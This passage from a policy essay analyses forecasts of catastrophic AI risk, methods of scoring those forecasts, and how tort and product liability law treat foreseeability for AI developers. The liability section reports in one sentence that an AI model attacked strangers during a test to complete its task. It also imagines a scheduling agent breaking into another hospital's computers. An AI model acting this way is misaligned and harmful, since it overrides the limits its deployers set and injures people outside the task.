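The largest recent set of such judgements is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It is the ninth wave of a survey of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events. In May and June, the institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The death threshold is close to the one in California's SB 53, but the damage threshold is a hundred times higher. The median expert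 said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by then.

Estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1% and 10%.

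These forecasts cover AI worldwide, so a developer would have to decide its own share of the risk. A company that assigned itself a fifth of the 31% would register about 6% for the years to 2035. Its rivals might all assign themselves much smaller shares, but a regulator could notice if the shares added up to far less than the total.

Medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the survey's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An average of the two would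 hide the most important finding, that informed people differ by a factor of about 170.

The form of a question can limit the answers. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks. This makes experts consider the whole range of outcomes. But those who use only whole points can't express a probability between zero and 1%, where many of the disputed estimates lie.

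Conditional questions are more useful to a developer than unconditional ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if language models passed certain tests or if developers adopted certain safeguards. The experts expected the chance to rise substantially if models passed the tests. A developer whose model passes one of them can't easily say that nobody had linked the result to a higher risk of an epidemic.

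Experts can also estimate the steps of an attack separately. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built nine models of cybercrime in this way. Each has the form

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

and the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each necessary step, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it. Small improvements at each step add up. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the figure is 59%.

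In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts filled in one of these models, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert gave about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate of a value with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

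The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases at least ten times larger than the model's. Two panels can therefore nearly agree about how an attack works and still differ widely on how much damage to expect. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

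Biological risk is probably harder to estimate than cyber risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, while experts on biological weapons must mostly reason about attacks that have never occurred. But the cyber data are incomplete. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish very little, victims often keep quiet, and failed attacks are especially hard to count, so the number of attempts used to calculate any success rate is partly a guess.

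### Scoring a single event

Suppose a developer says there is a 0.1% chance of a particular disaster in the next quarter, and an outside forecaster says 5%. One quarter's outcome can't prove either of them wrong, but it can be evidence in favour of one over the other. The strength of that evidence is the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasts assigned to that outcome.

| Outcome | Developer's probability | Outsider's probability | Evidence |
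|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 to 1 for the outsider |
| No disaster | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1.05 to 1 for the developer |

The likelihood ratio divides the probability one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the other gave, and its logarithm is the difference between their logarithmic scores. An auditor combines independent quarters by multiplying their ratios. If one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% per quarter and the other at 5%, it takes about 78 quarters without a disaster, or nearly 20 years, to offset the evidence from one disaster, since ln 50 / ln(0.999/0.95) ≈ 78. A developer that is right about a rare danger will therefore wait a long time for its record to show it, while one that is badly wrong may look slightly better every quarter until the disaster happens.

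There is a good theoretical reason to use this ratio. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) set three conditions for any method of ranking two forecasters over time. Roughly, the method must ignore who the forecasters are, must not favour one when the other's predictions fit better, and must give each some chance of winning when their predictions differ. They prove that a method based on the likelihood ratio is essentially the only one that meets all three. The higher-ranked forecaster can still be wrong. If a coin is fair, someone who always gives heads a 60% chance will, over many tosses, beat someone who always gives it 10%.

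The comparison also has to use an outsider chosen beforehand. If a hundred people publish forecasts, a few will give a high probability to almost any disaster, and a plaintiff's lawyer could find one of them afterwards and claim odds of 50 to 1. A register could prevent this by inviting one or two named outsiders to forecast every entry the developer forecasts. Periods without a failure would then also lower the scores of outsiders who had forecast high risks.

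Smaller disagreements take much longer to settle. Suppose the true chance is 2% and a developer keeps saying 1%, while a rival says 2%. The average evidence from one forecast, in logarithms, is

0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

If an auditor wants odds of 20 to 1 before concluding that the rival is better, the evidence has to add up to ln 20, or about 3.0. That takes roughly 765 independent forecasts on average, and the event would follow about 15 of them. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

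| True chance | Developer's forecast | Forecasts needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 765 |
| 10% | 1% | 21 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 213 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2,135 |

Scoring a couple of dozen forecasts can expose a developer that assigns a 1% chance to events that happen 10% of the time. But scoring can't distinguish a 2% risk from a 1% risk within the lifetime of most products. If an event's true chance is one in a thousand, even a tenfold understatement will normally go unnoticed.

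### Pooling forecasts, and failures that come together

No developer makes 765 comparable forecasts about disasters, so an auditor would have to pool forecasts from several developers. If five companies each released eight models a year and registered forecasts of 20 rare failures for each model, there would be 800 forecasts a year. The auditor could use these to test whether the industry as a whole was understating its risks. They would be weaker evidence about any one company, because one firm's overestimates could offset another's underestimates.

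Pooling also assumes that the forecasts are independent, and many would not be. Failures of the same model often share a cause. A broken filter, for example, may let the model give out instructions for poisons, explosives and malware all at once. A rough correction is to divide the number of forecasts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of forecasts for each release and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 forecasts per release and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so 800 forecasts are worth about 167 independent ones. Correlation between companies would reduce the effective number further, for example if the same attack worked on all their models.

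Ignoring correlation can also be unfair to a developer. A developer might register 100 possible failures, each with a 1% chance, that would all occur if one filter failed. If they do all occur, the developer may still have been right that the filter had a 1% chance of failing. But an auditor who treated the 100 failures as independent would calculate their joint probability as 0.01^100 and conclude that the developer had been far too confident. The developer can avoid this by registering one forecast for the filter and further forecasts for what will happen if it fails.

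*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that cyberattacks can cascade across connected systems. A single attack might therefore count as a thousand failures under a resolution rule based on victims, but as one failure under a rule based on causes.

### Scoring the steps before a disaster

Auditors can score a forecast of a disaster without waiting for one by measuring the more common events that would have to come first. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack this year at 1%. It reasons, in invented figures, that its safeguards will let through 1,000 dangerous replies, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to an attack. Auditors can't test the second number, but they can estimate the first by sampling conversations. If they find that the safeguards let through 5,000 such replies, the risk by the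 developer's own reasoning is about 5%, five times its forecast.

This also helps to locate a disagreement. An outsider who says 5% may agree about the 1,000 replies but think each is five times as dangerous. Then counting replies won't resolve their disagreement, and the two of them should look for another precursor, such as how often people in a controlled study can follow the model's instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants similarly worked together to look for near-term questions whose answers would do most to resolve their dispute about catastrophe.

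Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could continuously track a precursor to failure, the highest elicitation probability among real queries so far, and use its trend to forecast how much longer the model could run at low risk. This avoids some of the problems with their original method, because the queries are real and the forecaster can correct the trend as more arrive.

Precursor forecasts are the most practical option for catastrophic failures, but the link between any precursor and the disaster can change. A developer that knows auditors are counting dangerous replies has a reason to block the easy cases, most of which come from curious or careless people. The count might fall by 90% while the few capable and determined attackers get through as before. The register should therefore include the assumed link, so that critics can challenge it.

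### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Auditors need only the forecasts and the outcomes to score a developer on calibration alone, but a forecaster can pass such a test while knowing nothing about the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). If a forecaster must follow a fixed rule, some sequence of events will make its forecasts badly calibrated. If it may choose numbers partly at random, it can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever events occur.

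*Calibration*, a later review by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomness in it, the forecaster could calculate the chance of each event, round it to the nearest permitted number and be almost perfectly calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, going second in a game like this gives no advantage to a player who can randomise, so there must be a random strategy that works nearly as well without the announcement. The review also covers a broader result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same high probability.

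This strategy is less of a concern when AI developers forecast rare disasters, because it needs a long run of forecasts, with the result of each available before the next, and they would have neither. It would also leave a developer with no analysis to show an auditor who asked where its numbers came from. A developer could pass much more easily by forecasting 1% for every disaster and hoping none happens. If the true chance of each of 20 independent disasters is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none will happen and the developer will appear to have been right.

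The theorem is still a good reason not to rely solely on certifying a developer as "well calibrated". *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass, but such a test has to examine the forecaster's whole theory, including what the forecaster would have predicted had events gone differently. No company could write that down for its products. It is more practical to compare the developer with an outsider on the same entries, because most of the impossibility results concern a forecaster tested alone, and ignorance is easier to detect by comparison with someone who knows more.

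### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments should not act on such probabilities. Insurers can forecast car accidents because they have records of millions of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them with large ones. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters can only guess.

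The guesses vary widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants were well informed and spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a number without a method behind it is not an adequate explanation.

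They also think a good record at predicting other things can't show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

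Much of that difficulty comes from the set-up. The two forecasters predict different sets of events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill, and only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If both predicted the same events, and all the true probabilities were between 0 and 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough to tell them apart. That is still a large number, but an industry-wide register of rarer failures and their precursors could reach it in a few years if the outcomes were reasonably independent.

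The better reply is that a register uses forecasts to record what a company believed when it made a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on these probabilities, but they accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. If a developer wrote down 3% and released the model anyway, we learn something about the developer even if the true chance was 0.03% or 30%. A rating of "very low" also involves guesswork, because it depends on the same missing evidence, and it is harder to dispute. Murray and colleagues defend their own uncertain estimates on similar grounds, arguing that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

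This reply works only while the number is used only as a record. If a regulator blocked every model whose registered risk of catastrophe was above 1%, the decision would depend on whether someone guessed 0.9% or 1.1%, a difference that no evidence now available could justify. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would then apply in full. A regulator that wants a numerical limit should instead set it on a precursor that auditors can measure, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards.

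## How tort law decides whether a harm was foreseeable

A court would normally consider a developer's forecasts only after the developer's model had hurt someone and that person or their family had sued. Such suits fall under tort law, which lets people claim compensation from those who wrongfully harm them. In the United States, state judges make most tort law, so it differs from state to state. The most general tort claim is negligence, which means injuring someone through a lack of reasonable care.

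In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that relies on an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and he dies. If his family sue the developer for negligence, in most states they will have to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it breached this duty by acting carelessly, and that he would have lived if it had taken reasonable care. They must also prove that the carelessness was closely enough connected with his death (the "proximate cause" requirement) and that the law compensates this kind of injury.

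Foreseeability is relevant to duty, breach and proximate cause. A judge decides duty, while a jury usually decides the other two. How specifically they define the harm when asking whether it was foreseeable also varies. A developer can therefore win before a judge on a question that a jury might have decided the other way.

### Duty and the dispute in Palsgraf

The best-known American case on duty of care arose from an accident on a railway platform in New York. A man carrying a package jumped onto a moving train, and two guards pulled and pushed him aboard. The package, which contained fireworks, fell onto the rails and exploded. The shock knocked over scales further along the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000, but in 1928 New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three.

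Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, thought that any carelessness by the guards wronged only the man with the package. The railway had breached no duty to the woman, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing some way off. Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," a line lawyers still quote.

Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the public at large. He would have dealt with remote consequences under proximate cause, which he called "practical politics" rather than logic, and he would have upheld the jury's verdict. He also assessed foreseeability from the explosion onward, while Cardozo had assessed it from the moment the guard helped a man with a parcel. Given such an explosion, Andrews found it easy to predict that somebody on the platform would be hurt.

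CALI's torts casebook *Negligence* explains that judges are supposed to decide duty because they see many cases and can make one rule for similar ones. In practice, they often examine the facts of a single case closely. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023) describes a Texas case in which robbers attacked a visitor at an apartment complex. The trial judge held a two-day hearing with opposing experts before ruling that the owner had no duty to protect the visitor. The Texas Supreme Court upheld that result in 2017, but one of its justices, Don Willett, worried that the judge had in effect also decided questions meant for the jury.

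Cardi made the same complaint in *Purging Foreseeability* in 2005. He added that the word is elastic enough to hide a judge's real reasons, and cited a law professor who tells students that a foreseeable act might as well be called "strawberry shortcake".

The Restatement (Third) of Torts is meant to fix this. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes Restatements to summarise the law and sometimes to reform it, but they bind only courts that adopt them. Under this one, which the institute adopted in 2010, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. A judge can make an exception for a whole class of cases but must state the policy reason for it. Foreseeability is instead considered when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty, and a judge can take that question from the jury only if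 reasonable people could not disagree about the answer.

Steenson says Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska have adopted this approach, while Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have rejected it, mostly because it conflicted with their settled law. Abungu and Steenson disagree about Kentucky: Abungu lists it among the states that have dropped foreseeability from duty, while Steenson lists it among those that have encountered the Restatement without adopting it.

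Most states still consider foreseeability when they decide duty, but they don't agree on what has to be foreseeable. *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011) reviewed the case law of every US jurisdiction. According to Abungu, Cardi found the courts split almost equally into four groups: some emphasise the harm, some harm to the particular plaintiff, some the risk, and some refer to foreseeability without being specific. Most looked at the details of the individual injury. Others said they were asking about a class of risks, but often examined the details anyway to see whether the injury fitted the class. Only a handful consistently kept the question general. Abungu thinks little has changed since.

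In the hospital case, this could decide whether a jury hears the family's evidence. An Iowa court would start by presuming that the developer owed the patient a duty. In New York, which Abungu gives as an example of the detailed approach, the developer could argue that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. If the judge agreed, the case would end.

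California courts, where Raine and 32 related suits are pending, judge foreseeability in general terms when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, and a motorist who veered off the road hit the truck and died. The state's Supreme Court asked whether stopping beside a freeway is the sort of conduct that can lead to a collision, not whether anyone could have predicted this one. Under that approach, OpenAI is unlikely to succeed with a plea of "unforeseeable use" at the duty stage and would probably have to persuade a jury of it.

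### What a reasonable developer should have known

To decide breach, the jury asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have taken in its position. Cardi explains that this usually depends on how likely injury was, how severe it might have been, and what precautions were available. The Hand formula expresses this comparison in algebra. In Cardi's example, a driver who pulls onto the shoulder to watch the sunset may be acting reasonably on an empty country road but not on the Long Island Expressway at rush hour, where a collision is more likely and more serious.

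The jury considers the whole range of injuries the conduct might have caused. In another of Cardi's examples, two friends get equally drunk and fall asleep while driving home. One knocks down a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages but were equally negligent. By the same reasoning, the hospital agent's developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody would have expected this patient to be the victim. The jury would ask how often a scheduling agent could be expected to put patients in the wrong order, how badly that might hurt them, and what a careful developer would have done about it.

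The standard is objective. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that courts hold a newly licensed teenager and a racing driver to the same standard of driving. Similarly, a developer can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a common testing technique, and following industry practice doesn't protect it if the whole industry is careless. But courts wouldn't expect a reasonable developer to have used research that was not yet well established.

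Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer knew or should have known when it acted, which may differ from what the developer being sued wrote down. Suppose other companies had reported that scheduling agents neglect patients whose records are incomplete. A developer supplying such an agent to a hospital should have known this, even if its own forecasts gave the failure a probability of zero or left it out. But if one of its engineers had privately guessed that the agent might do something nobody in the field had seen or had reason to expect, the guess would not show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen it.

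However, a company's actual knowledge can also count against it. A developer that had found the problem in its own tests couldn't defend itself by showing that an ordinary developer would have missed it. The objective test therefore helps a defendant less than it might appear to, because a harm can count as foreseeable if the company either knew of the risk or should have known.

### The kind of harm and the path to it

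Proximate cause limits how far a careless person's liability extends. One common test is whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. The Restatement (Third) calls this limit "scope of liability" and uses a similar test, which is whether the harm was of the general type whose risk made the conduct careless. Three decisions from elsewhere in the common-law world show how much the outcome depends on how the harm is described and on the evidence.

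In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal set light to some cotton floating on the oil, the oil caught fire (Owen, 2009), and the fire badly damaged the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council, the court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's operators were liable only for foreseeable kinds of damage, rather than for all the direct consequences of their carelessness, as under an older English rule. A reasonable person would have expected the oil to foul the wharf but, on the evidence in that case, not to burn.

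In 1963 the House of Lords decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion severely burned one of them, aged eight. The explosion was unforeseeable, but anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. The boy won because his injury was of a foreseeable kind, even though it happened in an unexpected way.

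The two decisions are consistent if fire and fouling are different kinds of damage, while burns from a lamp and from an explosion are the same kind. That seems sensible, but the judges had no rule for where to draw the line. The boy would have lost if they had counted "injury by explosion" as a separate kind.

The owners of two other ships damaged in the Sydney fire also sued, with different evidence. In 1966, the Privy Council held that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire. A reasonable man would not have ignored that risk, because stopping the leak would have cost him nothing. The wharf's owners had reason not to argue in the first case that the fire was foreseeable, because their own welders might then have looked careless too. The same fire was thus held to be foreseeable after an earlier ruling that it was not. Under the second decision, a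 harm can be foreseeable without being probable, and neither decision set a minimum probability.

On this approach, the family in the hospital case should have little trouble showing proximate cause. If the developer was careless about how its agent ranked patients, late treatment is the kind of harm to expect, and the odd interaction in the data is only how it happened. Choi likewise thinks that, for AI in general, the precise manner of an injury does not matter as long as its general nature should have been foreseen. He also thinks a developer would have little success arguing that the AI was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation, because the developer had released a volatile system without proper controls.

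American courts don't apply the rule uniformly. Abungu notes that a claim can fail if the chain of events was unexpected, even if some harm was foreseeable. But courts have allowed some claims in which the chain of events was very strange. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The court held that his death was foreseeable.

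A developer would have a better argument that a harm was unforeseeable if its agent did something far outside its purpose. Suppose the agent, looking for a free operating theatre, broke into another hospital's computers and a patient there died. Both the conduct and the victim would be far from the risk of a badly ordered list. Before July 2026, a developer might have called this harm unforeseeable with some confidence. That would be harder now that Mythos 5 has attacked strangers during a test to complete its task.

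According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the modern trend is not to hold a defendant liable for a third party's misuse if that misuse was unforeseeable. They add that AI companies' own public warnings will tend to show that serious misuse is foreseeable. Choi thinks the argument that a harm was unforeseeable is stronger where a third party has retrained the model and it then behaves very differently from the original.

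### Does opacity make a harm unforeseeable?

Some legal scholars have doubted that these rules can work for AI at all. In a 2018 article on the "black box" problem, Yavar Bathaee observed that a system may find patterns and solutions that no human would think of. He asked how a reasonable person could be expected to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it can't. Ryan Calo and Matthew Scherer had argued similarly. On this view, the developer of the hospital agent might escape liability because nobody could have worked out in advance how the agent would rank this patient.

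But a developer that can't predict a particular decision can still test the agent to estimate how often such decisions will go wrong. If the agent wrongly delays one urgent patient in 10,000 and schedules a million urgent operations a year, about 100 patients will wait too long. The developer can't say which ones, just as a carmaker can't say whose brakes will fail. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were typically within a factor of about 1.5, although its staff could not have explained most of the individual replies. Bathaee's argument is much stronger for kinds of behaviour that nobody has yet seen or tested for, because there is no rate to measure.

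Abungu objects to the argument on different grounds, saying that opacity results from developers' own choices. They choose complex neural networks over simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, because neural networks perform better, and they choose to let agents act without step-by-step instructions. In his view, they shouldn't then be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. He anticipates the reply that the whole industry builds its models this way, and answers that courts have often found an industry's customs negligent.

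This argument is more persuasive about fairness than about engineering. No decision tree can do what a modern agent does, so a developer's choice was often between an opaque agent and no agent. The developer still chose to sell the agent for work in which errors can kill. But even if it is to blame for the opacity, that doesn't show that it could have foreseen the harm. Abungu accepts this distinction, which is why he argues for relaxing the legal test instead of claiming that plaintiffs already meet it.

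He proposes that judges, when deciding duty, treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. Courts that allow policy exceptions to duty would reserve them for extraordinary situations, such as a serious threat to national security. The tests for breach and proximate cause would stay as they are. The patient's family would therefore reach a jury even in New York, but they could still lose if the developer convinced the jurors that it had tested the agent carefully. In Iowa the change would make little difference. The proposal also does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a victim whose bank account was emptied by an agent that a user had told to make money.

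Gabriel Weil applies a similar idea to proximate cause. He thinks courts should hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. He admits that complicated alignment failures make foreseeability very uncertain. Maarten Herbosch argues more generally that negligence law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul, and that it is enough for the category of harm to be foreseeable to a reasonable developer or user. Either approach would help the patient's family, since every developer of scheduling software knows that it can put patients in the wrong order, but the family would still have to prove that this developer had been careless.

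The hospital case is easy for all of these proposals because "treated too late" is an obvious category. When an agent does something stranger, a judge who asks about categories still has to decide how broad they should be. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges will decide this the same way. They note that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair, and that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. They expect that states could differ just as much over AI. A broad category would reduce this disagreement at the duty stage, but some of it would probably return when juries and appellate judges considered proximate cause.

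Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is more concerned about the cost of proving breach. A family might find enough evidence of carelessness in a developer's files, but the expense could force them to accept a low settlement or not to sue at all. He proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury should be allowed to infer carelessness from the malfunction itself. The patient's family could then show the jury the agent's ranking without first reconstructing how the developer had tested the agent.

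### The first rulings on chatbots

Courts have had few chances to choose between these approaches. The most important early decision came from a federal court in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss most of her case, including her negligence claim.

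In Florida, a duty of care arises when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others. To let the negligence claim proceed, the court had to accept that Garcia's complaint described such a risk. But at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a valid claim. Ramakrishnan treats the order as some initial evidence that plaintiffs in egregious cases will be able to get their carelessness claims before a jury. That is plausible, but the court had not yet examined any evidence of what the company could have foreseen. It never did, because by January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones.

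A California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about foreseeability. The developer of the hospital agent, for example, could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to do what it did.

### Foreseeability in product liability

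The *Garcia* court also treated Character.AI as a product, at least for claims about the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, so in principle an injured person doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

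Manufacturers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver was injured when a head-on collision drove the steering column into his head. General Motors argued that nobody intends cars to collide, but a federal appeals court held that collisions are a foreseeable part of driving, so the company had to take reasonable care to make them less dangerous. A chatbot company that forbids users to discuss suicide methods is in a similar position, because it can expect some of them to do so anyway.

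A manufacturer may argue that it isn't liable for a danger that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let asbestos companies use it against claims that they had failed to warn workers. The court reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's blameworthiness, and that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices. It also wanted to avoid long and confusing trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier.

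Two years later, the same court decided *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, in which a child's teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about. But it required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been reasonably available. This is a sensible compromise for AI as well, because the developer, not the family, has the test results. Under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), California also limits the duty to warn to dangers that were knowable at the time, but it requires the plaintiff to prove that they were knowable.

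The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, will soon apply a stricter standard to software, including AI, which it expressly counts as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. Under the directive, the opacity that Bathaee argues protects developers can therefore help victims.

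The directive keeps a version of the state-of-the-art defence, usually called the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that similar words in the previous directive refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of industry custom. A developer could therefore be liable in Europe for overlooking a discovery that, on Choi's account, an American court would not have expected it to use.

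| Rule | Knowledge that counts | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence | What the developer knew, or a reasonable developer should have known | The injured person |
| *Beshada*, failure to warn | None; the danger need not have been knowable | Nobody |
| *Feldman*, failure to warn | What the maker knew or should have known | The maker |
| *Anderson*, failure to warn | What the best prevailing scientific knowledge made knowable | The injured person |
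| EU development-risk defence | The most advanced accessible knowledge | The maker |

The relevant date also differs, because the new directive covers knowledge that becomes available while a product remains within the manufacturer's control, as a hosted AI model usually does. A developer might release an agent like the hospital's in January and still control it in June. If researchers discovered in March that such agents neglect patients with incomplete records, the developer could not defend itself by showing that this was unknown in January.

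Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and they don't all have to offer the defence. A state that excluded it under the old directive, as Finland and Luxembourg did, may continue to exclude it. Others may exclude it for particular types of product if they can show that this serves the public interest and is proportionate. The same accident could therefore lead to liability in Finland but not in a state that offers the defence.

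The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December, so the old directive will still govern an agent released before then. But the new directive's preamble treats a substantial modification as a new release, even if the change comes from a software update or the system's own learning. Since developers update their models every few months, many agents already in use could soon come under the new rules.

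## What a recorded probability would do in a lawsuit

Suppose that, the day before releasing a model, a developer records a 0.1% chance that within a year someone will get past the model's safeguards and use it in an attack on a power grid that kills about 1,100 people. Its engineers have proposed a second filter that would cost $2 million and halve the risk, but the developer leaves it out. The attack happens, and the victims' families sue.

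The developer probably wouldn't claim that nobody could have predicted what its model did. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour that way. He thinks the argument would invite punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation to punish a defendant. (OpenAI's plea of "unforeseeable use" in Raine concerned what the user did.) Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions. In its answer in Raine, OpenAI also claimed that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A family facing that defence would want to know what failure rate the company expected after those tests, and could find it in a register.

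### Getting the forecast before a jury

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers to prove that what it says is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements, including its employees' statements about their work, when the opposing party offers them. The families could therefore use the 0.1% forecast against the developer even if nobody who worked on it testified.

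The Raine case is in state court, where California's Evidence Code applies instead. California has a similar rule for a party's own statements but is stricter about statements by employees, who generally need authority to speak for the company. An official register entry would easily meet that test, but a worried engineer's message to a colleague might not.

A developer can't use this rule to introduce its own low forecast as proof that the risk was low. It can usually offer the forecast to show what it believed at the time, or have an expert defend the figure. If the families show the jury one alarming entry, Rule 106 lets the developer add any related entries that the jury ought in fairness to see. A judge can also exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, but the developer would struggle to argue this when the dispute is about what it knew.

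A recorded probability would show that the developer knew of the danger, which can be enough to make the harm foreseeable. It wouldn't show that the developer was careless, since every useful product has known risks. A low number wouldn't prove that the developer was careful, either. If the developer had recorded 0.001% after an afternoon's discussion, the jury could ask whether a reasonable developer would have done more work and reached a higher figure.

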